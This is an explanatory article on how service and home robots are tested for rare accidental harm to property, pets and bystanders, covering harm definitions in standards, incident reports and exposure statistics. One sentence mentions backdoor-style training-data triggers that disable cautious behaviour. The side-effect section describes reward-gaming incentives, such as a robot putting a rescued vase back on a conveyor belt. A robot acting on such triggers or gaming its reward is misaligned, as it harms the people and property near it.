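# Testing household and service robots for rare accidental damage to property, animals and bystanders

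## Service robots and how their safety is tested

ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, defines a service robot as one that does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial production, at home or at work. Examples in the standard include cleaning and giving people guidance or information (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*). A service robot shares its floor with carpets, cables, pets, toddlers and passers-by, and can damage or injure any of them during an ordinary job, whereas an industrial arm usually works behind a fence, near people who know what it does.

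A few hundred trials will show whether a robot often knocks cups off tables, but they are too few to show whether it pulls a pan of boiling water onto someone once in a hundred thousand hours. A fleet of a thousand robots, each working an hour a day, reaches that many hours in just over three months.

The most common service robot is the robot vacuum, a low disc weighing a few kilograms that can scratch a table leg or suck up an earring. Home humanoids have arms and hands, so they can lift a hot pan and might drop it. Warehouse vehicles carry shelves and pallets along aisles where people walk. Cleaning robots in public places scrub floors or clear litter; Memmesheimer and colleagues studied one in a park and another in a pedestrian underpass. Sidewalk delivery robots carry meals and parcels at roughly walking pace, past dogs and people in wheelchairs. Driverless delivery vans do much the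 same job on the road, but they are only borderline service robots because the law treats them as vehicles.

### From sensors to motors

All these machines run the same loop. Sensors such as cameras, laser rangefinders, bumper switches and joint-angle gauges take readings. A program called the policy turns the readings into movement commands, the motors carry them out, and the sensors read again. Engineers write much of a simple robot vacuum's policy by hand, with rules such as "if the bumper switch closes, stop, back up and turn." In newer robots with arms, the policy is usually a neural network trained on recordings of people steering the robot through a task. Many robots also have safety functions, which are parts of the machine designed to prevent harm whatever the policy commands, such as a bumper that cuts the motors. Engineers grade these functions by performance level, which limits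 how often they may fail dangerously.

A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further to produce robot actions. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which controls a simulated robot with a wheeled base, a jointed torso and two seven-joint arms with grippers. One camera on the head and one on each wrist supply images of 224 by 224 pixels. The larger part of the model encodes these images and the positions of the joints. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random numbers and refines them into 30 successive commands, each a list of 21 numbers: three for the base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

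No code in that path is specifically for glassware or cats, so if the robot avoids them, it does so because of its training examples.

Larchenko and colleagues took a shortcut by giving their model a learned code for each of 100 fixed tasks instead of a sentence describing the task. This works in a contest with a published task list but would not work in a home, where the owner will ask for things that nobody listed. Such requests make the newer robots harder to test. Engineers can list most of what might go wrong with a robot vacuum, such as stairs, cables, pet mess or a sleeping cat, but they have no such list for a robot that takes open-ended requests.

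*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes robot safety as a spectrum. At one end is physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of dangerous physical states such as collisions. At the other is semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and what people use them for. A program that checks only shapes and distances can barely distinguish a blanket on a chair from a blanket on a space heater. An owner who asks a robot to clean the kitchen assumes it will not mix bleach with ammonia. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such constraint. They also give a less serious example, in which a robot fetches a bag of chips as asked but crushes the chips in its grip.

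Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social questions.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot load or a battery, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, mechanical hazards are among the most prominent in robots, though electrical and thermal ones also occur.

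Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A robot that drops a plastic cup every week may well pose less risk than one that drops a full kettle beside a child every ten years, even though the cup falls about 500 times as often. Someone who tests only for frequent failures will wrongly rank the robot that drops the kettle as safer.

A count of harms means little without the exposure, which is the number of hours, miles or tasks the count covers. Three injuries in a thousand hours would probably end a product, but the same number in a hundred million hours might go unnoticed. If a robot vacuum ruins something valuable once in ten million runs, no laboratory would detect the problem by running the machine. Yet a million such vacuums, each running 200 times a year, would make 200 million runs and cause about 20 of these accidents annually.

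In design standards, exposure also means how long or how often a person is within reach of a hazard. Memmesheimer and colleagues list it alongside the severity of the possible injury and the person's chance of avoiding it. These factors help determine how reliable a safety function has to be. The chance of avoiding injury varies widely, since a baby on a rug cannot step aside as a warehouse worker can.

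### Four kinds of test

Assessors can review a robot's design without running it. They read the drawings, circuit diagrams and source code, list the hazards, and check that the design deals with each. Memmesheimer and colleagues write that an outside body assessing a machine typically combines such a review with practical experiments. Reviews are good at finding failures that might not turn up in years of trials. For example, an engineer can trace the wire to the emergency stop on paper and work out what would happen if it broke. Reviews are much weaker on a learned policy, because the source code of a neural network shows its structure and how its developers trained it, but almost nothing about how the robot will handle a wine glass.

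Physical laboratory tests use the actual machine under controlled, repeatable conditions. Testers might stand a cylinder in the robot's path in place of a person and record whether the robot stops in time. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, describes one cylinder for a standing person and another for someone lying down. The result reflects the robot's real brakes, sensors and weight, but trials are slow and each covers only one arrangement of objects. Sinha and colleagues add that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe. Most existing procedures also come from industry, and Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that these are based on the assumption that people are healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace, which does not describe the people in a park well.

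Simulation replaces the robot and its surroundings with a physics model in software. The policy receives computed images instead of camera images, and its commands move a simulated arm. Nothing real gets broken, and testers can run many copies at once. Larchenko and colleagues ran six simulators on a single graphics processor, at a combined speed faster than real time. Simulation is therefore the obvious way to run a very large number of trials before a product goes on sale. Its weakness is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. If a simulated glass slides where a real one would tip over, running more simulated tests won't correct the error. Sinha and colleagues therefore want developers to combine many imperfect simulated tests with a limited number of real ones, using statistics that allow for the mismatch.

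In monitored use, the robot works among the people it will serve while staff watch, keep records and step in if necessary. Between 2023 and 2025, Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated their two cleaning robots and a library assistant robot on site twice each, moving from controlled conditions towards public operation. They found that uniform measurements captured only some of the problems that arose in realistic settings. Monitoring can continue after sale through logs, complaints and accident reports. Sinha and colleagues think it should, as is already standard for driverless cars. The method's great strength is that the situations are real and occur as often as they do in ordinary use, but it records a rare harm only after it has happened.

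### Home robots in late 2026

Simple service robots are already a mass product. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37% on the year before, and almost 250,000 professional service robots, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. These figures come from the federation's announcement, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), and cover only a sample of 238 suppliers, not the whole industry. The federation also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids for commercial and professional work.

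Humanoid robots for private homes are only starting to arrive. Ian Stewart, a product-liability lawyer writing for CLM, a body for insurance-claims professionals, describes three. Figure AI placed its Figure 03 in homes for early trials in late 2025. Around the same time, Unitree started shipping the R1 at $4,900, and 1X Technologies began selling NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. It is unclear how many NEOs are working in homes. Stewart describes many of these machines as already in use, but Mielnik (2026), in the July Polish article *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026.

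The accounts agree that a person does part of the robot's work. Stewart puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60 to 70%, with a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset supplying the rest. A Russian report from late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), likewise describes a robot that is on sale but works under an operator's control. So if a hundred NEOs go a year without breaking anything, the operators deserve some of the credit, and the safety record will not apply to a later version that works alone. The hardware may be ahead of the software. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, notes that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

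Some of the most detailed public figures on how well robots do chores on their own come from simulation. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) set entrants 100 full-length household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven simulated scenes. A run counts as a full success only if the robot meets every goal condition. Otherwise it earns partial credit equal to the fraction of conditions met.

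The claim that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, which was circulating in spring 2026, is out of date. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) took the figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and it matches the 12.4% success rate of the team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner completed 48.2% of its runs and that the team's own system, which came second, completed 41.2%. The 2026 challenge had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit of 1.5 times the average human time, down from double in 2025. The improvement did not come from easier new tasks, since He and colleagues' system still succeeded 38.1% of the time on the 50 tasks from 2025 in their own evaluation.

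General-purpose AI models have also become competitive at controlling robots. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of the tasks to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which controlled the simulated robot with observation and motion tools. It averaged 0.639 on the partial-credit score, compared with 0.108 for their purpose-built policy on the same tasks.

Averages hide large differences between tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from another entry that year, reports ten successes in ten runs at cooking hot dogs and two in ten at cooking bacon.

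None of these percentages measures damage. The score depends only on the goal conditions, so a robot that puts every dirty dish in the sink but knocks a vase off the counter loses no points unless the vase is part of the goal. A failed run may also be harmless, as when a robot stands still until time runs out.

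## Which harms count as collateral damage

Collateral damage means unintended harm to people, animals or property that were not the object of the robot's task. If a robot drops a plate it was carrying to the sink, the broken plate is a task failure, but if a shard then cuts the dog's paw, the cut is collateral damage. When a robot spills tea in its owner's lap, the lost tea is a task failure and the scald is collateral damage. The two categories overlap when a care robot lifts a patient out of bed. The patient is the object of the task, so a fall counts as both.

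An owner who hands a robot a crystal bowl accepts some risk to the bowl, and can carry it by hand next time, but hasn't accepted a risk to the television behind it. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also separates failure at the task from failure to protect the surroundings. If a robot leaves a lamp in place because moving it would break a pitcher, the paper counts this as failing the task but protecting the surroundings. It excludes privacy breaches unless they lead to physical harm, but includes damage to the robot itself.

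The word "unintended" excludes misuse, in which someone orders the harm, and hacking. Sinha and colleagues group both under adversarial actors. An attacker might edit a warning sign out of the robot's camera images, or plant a trigger phrase in its training data that switches off cautious behaviour. Testers have a statistical reason to count such cases separately. Past accident rates can help predict future ones if conditions stay similar, but an attacker chooses when to strike and may hit every robot running the same software at once.

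People sometimes give robots bad instructions without malice. Sinha and colleagues describe a range from users who idly test a mildly unsafe request to people who turn the robot into a weapon, with ordinary users in between who stumble on unsafe behaviour by accident. Safety engineers speak of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could easily have predicted. For example, if a toddler is hurt while riding on a robot vacuum, the injury counts as accidental. So does a scald after an impatient owner tells the robot to hurry with the coffee, a request that Tsai and colleagues expect a robot to handle by limiting its speed or refusing.

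### Official definitions of harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is written for the committees that draft safety standards. Its definition of harm covers people's injuries and ill health, and extends to property and the environment. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces this definition in its entry *Harm*. The 2014 edition of the guide dropped the word "physical", which had come before "injury" in the 1999 edition.

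Committees may choose a narrower scope. According to a note in the guide, quoted on the sales page for the British edition (BSI's *Safety aspects*), the guide can apply to people only, to people and property, or to people, property and the environment. ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment of machinery, takes the narrowest option. Its 2010 edition defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and expressly leaves out domestic animals, property and the environment. This is defensible in a factory, where the firm that chose the machine bears the cost of a crushed pallet, but a robot in a flat may crush something that belongs to a guest, who did not choose the robot.

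The definition of harm in IEC Guide 116, on risk assessment for low-voltage equipment, covers "persons, property, and livestock", according to the entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. Electropedia also has a second entry for *harm*, with the 1999 wording from Guide 51. ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, is the closest fit for homes. Tsai and colleagues summarise it as addressing hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

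| Document | Bruised visitor | Injured cat | Broken vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Counts | Counts only as property | Counts |
| IEC Guide 116 (2010) | Counts | Doubtful, since a cat is hardly livestock | Counts |
| ISO 12100 (2010) | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| ISO 13482 | Counts | Counts where relevant | Counts where relevant |

Suppose that in 500 trials a home robot bruises one visitor, pinches a cat's tail three times and breaks 40 objects unrelated to its tasks. A tester using the ISO 12100 definition records one harm. A tester using Guide 51, and treating the cat as property, records 44. Both could honestly publish harm rates for the same robot that differ by a factor of 44. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) describes collisions in which two delivery robots shattered the glass of bus shelters without injuring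 anyone. Under the ISO 12100 definition, these collisions caused no harm.

None of the four documents clearly covers wild animals. A toad hit by a robot mower is neither livestock nor a domestic animal, and it is nobody's property. Guide 51 could cover it as part of the environment, but a tester would have to decide that harming one toad counts as environmental damage.

### Damage without contact

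Many robot tests measure whether the machine touched something and how hard, but a robot can break an object without touching it. Tsai and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm lifts the lamp along a path that clears every object, but the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher over the edge, breaking it.

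The case is hypothetical, but Tsai and colleagues turn it into a test that a laboratory could run. Testers would keep the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher fixed, and change only whether the lamp's cord can pull the pitcher when the lamp moves. They would then record whether the robot changes its behaviour and whether the pitcher moves or spills. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has not taken the cord into account, even if the pitcher survives. Tsai and colleagues also cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a system called CORE, which infers safety rules from camera images and keeps the robot within the resulting boundaries. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials are few, but they suggest that working out what could cause harm is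 harder than enforcing the boundaries.

A robot can also do damage by stopping. In another experiment that Tsai and colleagues describe, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds under a controller that ignored the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. If the arm were carrying hot coffee and a child were in the way, the faster stop might avoid a collision but cause a burn. The burn would still be collateral damage, even though the robot stopped to prevent harm.

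At about six in the evening on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. The driver of a city bus braked hard, causing standing passengers to fall, but the bus still hit the robot. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) relays a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR that up to nine people were injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, gives the figure as "at least nine", although ERR reported nine as the maximum.

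The two companies disagree about what happened next. Andrei Novikov, a board member of the municipal bus company Tallinn Transport, said that the robot drove away and that police would look into why. Starship said its telemetry showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The company blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots around the junction while it investigated, and AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* adds that it announced software changes. Wilkins quotes Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, as saying that "exceptional situations do occur", but a fleet that works in a city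 should expect bright advertisements near crossings on dark October evenings.

The robot touched none of the injured passengers, so a test that counted collisions with pedestrians would have recorded nothing. If the robot then completed its delivery, the task log would show a success. Counting contact can also overstate harm. In April 2020, according to Daily Baltic, a delivery robot in Tallinn struck the wheel of a turning bus and nobody was hurt.

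Causation is a better criterion than contact. A harm meets it if it would not have happened had the robot stayed out of the way, so the pitcher and the bus passengers both count. On its own, this test is too broad, since it would include an owner who trips over the doormat on the way to show the robot to a neighbour. Requiring that the harm be foreseeable can exclude such cases. A company that sends robots across roads can predict an accident like the one in Tallinn, because drivers brake for obstacles and standing passengers fall when they do, whereas tripping over the doormat has little to do with how the robot behaves. Confusing signals may have contributed in Tallinn, which would matter to a court dividing the liability, but the injuries count either way.

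### Damage that appears later

Some harm becomes visible only after the test has ended. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse the cloth, but is interrupted by another job. Later its owner asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot's camera cannot show whether paint remains, and the task record may list the cloth as cleaned. The robot wipes the chair and leaves paint on it, perhaps days after the spill.

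A laboratory can cheaply test whether a robot's cleaning cloth stains other objects by using washable paint and replaceable white fabric. Testers would present the same final scene after three different histories: in one the robot checked that the cloth was clean, in another something interrupted the rinse, and in the third a record listed the cleaning as complete. They would measure how much paint reached the fabric. An ordinary trial would give all three histories the same score because it ends when the floor is clean.

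Which harms a test counts depends partly on how long testers observe, because some damage appears late. A wet cup may take an afternoon to mark a wooden table, and a slightly loosened hose may drip for a week before anyone sees the stain on the ceiling below. Longer observation also makes causes harder to establish, because other people may have been near the hose in the meantime. Testers can inspect the room again after a fixed delay and compare it with a matching room where no robot worked. Homes have no matching room, so the robot's logs may be the main evidence.

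### Side effects and the vase in the path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose job is to carry a box across a room, with a vase standing in the shortest path. If the robot's reward depends only on moving the box, knocking over the vase doesn't reduce the reward, and going around it takes longer. The paper calls the broken vase a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a house contains thousands of other objects, too many to write a penalty for each.

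One proposal is to penalise change in general. The robot's score becomes the task reward minus λ × d, where d measures how much the surroundings differ from a reference state and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the reference is the room as the robot found it, the penalty covers changes that other people make, so the robot can score higher by stopping someone from drinking a glass of water. Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss using the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing as the reference instead. This is close to a mathematical version of the causal test for the bus passengers.

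The formula works poorly when the task itself consists of making changes. Suppose d counts changes, and a clean kitchen earns 50 points but requires 42 changes, such as moving dishes and emptying the bin. A shortcut past the vase saves time worth 2 points but breaks the vase, adding a forty-third change. The robot will go around the vase only if λ is greater than 2, but then the penalty for the 42 necessary changes exceeds 84 points, so the robot does best by standing still. It will clean the kitchen only if λ is below about 1.21, and then it takes the shortcut and breaks the vase, because the 2 extra points exceed the penalty for one more change. No value of λ therefore produces both a clean kitchen and an intact vase.

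A designer could exempt the 42 intended changes, but that requires a list for every task, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, instead penalise the loss of states that the robot could otherwise have reached. Moving a dish incurs a small penalty because the robot can move it back, while breaking a vase incurs a larger one because the robot cannot restore it. This helps with tidying but much less with cooking, which involves irreversible changes such as cracking eggs. Reversibility is also a poor guide to harm, because an injury such as a bruise hurts even though it heals.

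Judging a robot's effects against what would have happened if it had done nothing also causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have smashed if the robot had done nothing, so a penalty for departing from that outcome gives the robot an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. To remove this incentive, they instead compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But doing nothing is harmless only from a safe starting point, and a robot holding a full kettle over a toddler could scald the child if it switched off its motors.

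Tsai and colleagues would instead give the robot a protected outcome, such as "do not damage the pitcher", separately from the task. It would stay in force until an authorised person changes it or physical evidence shows that it no longer applies. A tester can directly score whether the robot met it, and the robot is free to change anything else in the room. However, somebody has to name what needs protecting, and in a home that list has no obvious end. This is still the more usable approach for testing, because a tester can inspect the whole room afterwards and judge damage that nobody listed in advance.

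### Scratches, pets and people

Combining a scratched floor and an injured child in one score requires an exchange rate, and the obvious candidate is money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million for 2023, for use in cost-benefit analyses of its rules. If a scratch costs $50, one death equals 264,000 scratches, and the score would rate a software update that prevents 300,000 scratches but kills one more person as an improvement.

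Supporters of a single monetary scale can reply that developers already weigh different harms against each other when they decide what to fix first, and that others can criticise a rate if it is explicit. Governments make similar trade-offs in road safety. But most people who accept the risks of traffic also travel, whereas a home robot mainly benefits its owner and may injure someone else, such as a visiting grandchild. A single monetary total does not show how benefits and injuries are distributed.

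The disagreement is sharper over pets. The law in many countries treats a cat as property, and a cat from a shelter may cost less than a lamp. Few owners would rank harm to the cat below damage to the lamp, and the cat's pain is bad for the cat whatever its price. How much weight to give that harm is a moral judgement, so more careful measurement can't settle it.

Even a scale that covers only harm to people can leave out how many were hurt. The Machine Record lists the Tallinn accident, which involved nine people on a bus, as "Minor injury", a label that would also fit one person with a bruised shin.

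A combined score also has a statistical weakness, even for someone who accepts the exchange rate. A robot might make a $50 scratch every ten hours and kill someone once in ten million hours. The scratches would cost $5 an hour and the deaths, at the transport department's figure, $1.32 an hour. A thousand-hour test would produce about a hundred scratches, enough for a fair estimate of their cost, but would have about one chance in ten thousand of including a death. The score would look well supported while omitting the deaths, which make up about a fifth of the expected cost. The numerical damage scores that some simulators produce have the same weakness if testers read them as a measure of overall safety. Separate counts for people, animals and property, each divided by severity and reported with its hours of exposure, would at least show that no deaths were recorded and over how many hours.

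## How much testing it takes to show that a harm is rare

School algebra is enough to work out how high a robot's death rate could still be after a thousand hours without a death.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same chance p of causing a particular harm in every hour it runs, and the outcome of one hour has no effect on any other. Its chance of getting through one hour without the harm is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n hours is (1 − p)^n. After n harm-free hours, a tester asks how high p could be before such a clean result becomes implausible. By convention, implausible means a chance below 5%, so the highest rate that still fits the result satisfies

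(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot runs for 500 hours without breaking anything, the 95% upper bound on its breakage rate is about 3/500, or six breakages per thousand hours. Statisticians call dividing three by the length of the test the rule of three. The approximation is rough only for very short tests. After ten hours without a breakage, it gives an upper bound of 0.30 per hour, while the exact formula gives 0.26.

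The bound means only that a robot with a higher rate would get through the test without a harm less than one time in twenty, not that the robot has a 95% probability of being safe. A tester who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, and one who accepts 50% can use 0.7. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. If harms occur during the test, the number for 95% confidence rises from 3 to 4.7 after one harm and 6.3 after two.

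### Ten test robots and a hundred thousand sold ones

Suppose a company sells 100,000 home robots and each runs two hours a day. They run 73 million hours a year in total, so a harm that occurs once per million hours would happen about 73 times a year. To show before the launch that the rate is below one per million hours, the company needs 3 million harm-free hours of testing. Ten test robots running day and night log 87,600 hours a year, so they would need about 34 years. If the true rate were one per million hours, those ten robots would have a 92% chance of finishing their first year without causing the harm.

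| Rate to rule out | Harm-free hours needed | Ten robots, day and night | 100,000 robots, two hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 12.5 days | Less than a day |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3.4 years | 1.5 days |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 34 years | 15 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 340 years | 5 months |
| 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million | 3,400 years | 4 years |

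A laboratory with ten robots can complete the testing in the table's top row in under two weeks, but that row covers only minor damage such as chipped cups and scuffed skirting boards. Scalds and deaths belong in the lower rows, which require more testing.

Even a good robot may fail such a test. A robot that causes the harm once in two million hours, half the rate the company wants to rule out, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without causing it. A robot with a tenth of the rate the company wants to rule out still fails about a quarter of the time. The company therefore has to build a robot much safer than it hopes to claim, or plan a longer test that allows for a few harms.

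### One crash in a million miles

Coco Robotics runs roughly 1,000 delivery robots in the United States and Europe, according to Fortune (2026). After one of them broke the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, the company said that none of its other robots had "collided with a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries. It called the crash a "rare, isolated event", according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*.

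We can treat this as one crash in exactly a million miles, where λ is the average number of crashes per million miles. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of no crashes is e^(−λ) and the chance of exactly one is λ × e^(−λ). The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which the chance of at least one crash is 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives about 0.03. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of one crash or none is 2.5%. Solving (1 + λ) × e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives about 5.6.

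With one crash in a million miles, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one crash in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. The usual plus-or-minus formula would give a range of −0.96 to 2.96 crashes per million miles, but a crash rate can't be negative. Kalra and Paddock use that formula only when they expect more than 30 events, and refer readers to exact intervals for smaller counts.

Assuming each of the 1,000 robots covered ten miles a day, the fleet would drive 3.65 million miles a year, and the interval would run from one broken shelter in eleven years to twenty a year. The company quoted its mileage because a robot had just crashed, so the count may have stopped at the first crash. If it did, the upper limit would be 3.7 instead of 5.6, which is still too high to show that such crashes are rare.

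The choice of which events to count matters as much as the statistics. In January 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Coco Robotics*, a Coco robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami for about 15 minutes until a train destroyed it. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot was not making a delivery at the time. The accident falls outside Coco's March figure both because a train is not a structure like a bus shelter and because the robot was not travelling delivery miles. A tester who counted every collision that destroyed property, including the robot itself, would have at least two events. Two events in a million miles give an interval of 0.24 to 7.2 per million miles, although the mileage would then have to include trips between deliveries.

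Coco later used a vaguer phrase, "the first incident of this kind", which GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* quotes. Almost any accident is the first of its kind if described narrowly enough. It is still reasonable to count broken bus shelters, as long as the category is defined before the accident happens. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, describes the same temptation to choose a convenient category among driverless-car companies, which can count only paid insurance claims, or only crashes that were mostly their vehicle's fault.

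### Hours that count for less

The 3/n bound assumes that the test hours are independent, the robot doesn't change and the test conditions match real use. Household testing can easily violate all three assumptions at once.

Ten robots that run for 34 years in ten homes accumulate 3 million hours, but they cover only ten homes. Suppose one home in twenty has a glass table that the robot's cameras miss. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten test homes has one. The robot then passes, and about 5,000 of the 100,000 buyers own a table it may break. When a harm depends on the home, the sample size is the number of homes. If the robot causes no damage in ten homes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of homes have the problem.

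Failures also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several causes. For example, a system may enter conditions it cannot handle and stay in them, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely. Robots that share software can also fail together. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes how one error caused several Coco robots to reroute simultaneously as they left their station. This was a nuisance, but a similar error could make many robots perform the same dangerous manoeuvre at about the same time, after months in which all of them had operated safely.

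Salako and Zhao allow for clustering by using a model with two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that it fails given that the previous run failed. If runs are independent, the two are equal. In some of their scenarios, an assessor should be less confident after a perfect record than after a record with some failures, because a system with strongly clustered failures can also produce many successes in a row before its first cluster, whereas isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

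Koopman warns that each software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate the experience gathered before it. Popular Science reports that Coco's shelter crash happened while the company was switching to a new navigation system, so much of the million miles may have been driven with the old software. For the fleet of 100,000 home robots, a weekly update leaves 1.4 million hours per version. Even with no harms at all, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2.1 per million hours for each version. However many years the fleet ran, its record could not show a rate below one per million hours unless the company could justify combining data from different versions.

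Pooling test results across software versions requires an argument that no update raised the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much a bad repair may raise the failure rate. They see running the repaired software for a long time as the only way to become confident in the repair.

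Easy test conditions are probably the hardest of these faults to spot from a published figure. For example, a robot might injure dogs ten times per million hours in homes that have one, and cause comparable harm 0.1 times per million hours elsewhere. If homes with dogs make up 5% of test hours but 40% of hours after launch, the average rate rises almost sevenfold, from 0.6 to 4.1 per million hours, with no change to the robot or its software. Testers can run more of the dangerous cases and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling, but the correction depends on knowing how common those cases are in real homes.

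### What testing alone can reach

Aviation engineers faced this problem before home robots existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, the system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of over a million years of continuous testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

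They also examined whether developers could avoid this much testing by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

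Home robots have a less strict target. One harm per million hours falls within what Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability, which ranges from one failure per thousand hours to one per ten million. A thousand robots running day and night would complete the 3 million hours needed to show this in about four months. That is plausible for a maker of robot vacuums but expensive for a maker of $20,000 humanoids. For a death rate of one per hundred million hours, the same thousand robots would need 34 years.

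Testing two layers of protection separately and multiplying their failure rates would reduce the testing needed, but the result is valid only if the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if the true figure is once in ten million, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a home, a robot's cameras and bumper might both miss a glass shelf, because the cameras cannot detect the glass and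 the bumper passes underneath.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a tester would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years. Non-fatal injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

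In the same mailing-list discussion as Koopman, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass use, but Jones's cars would already be in mass use.

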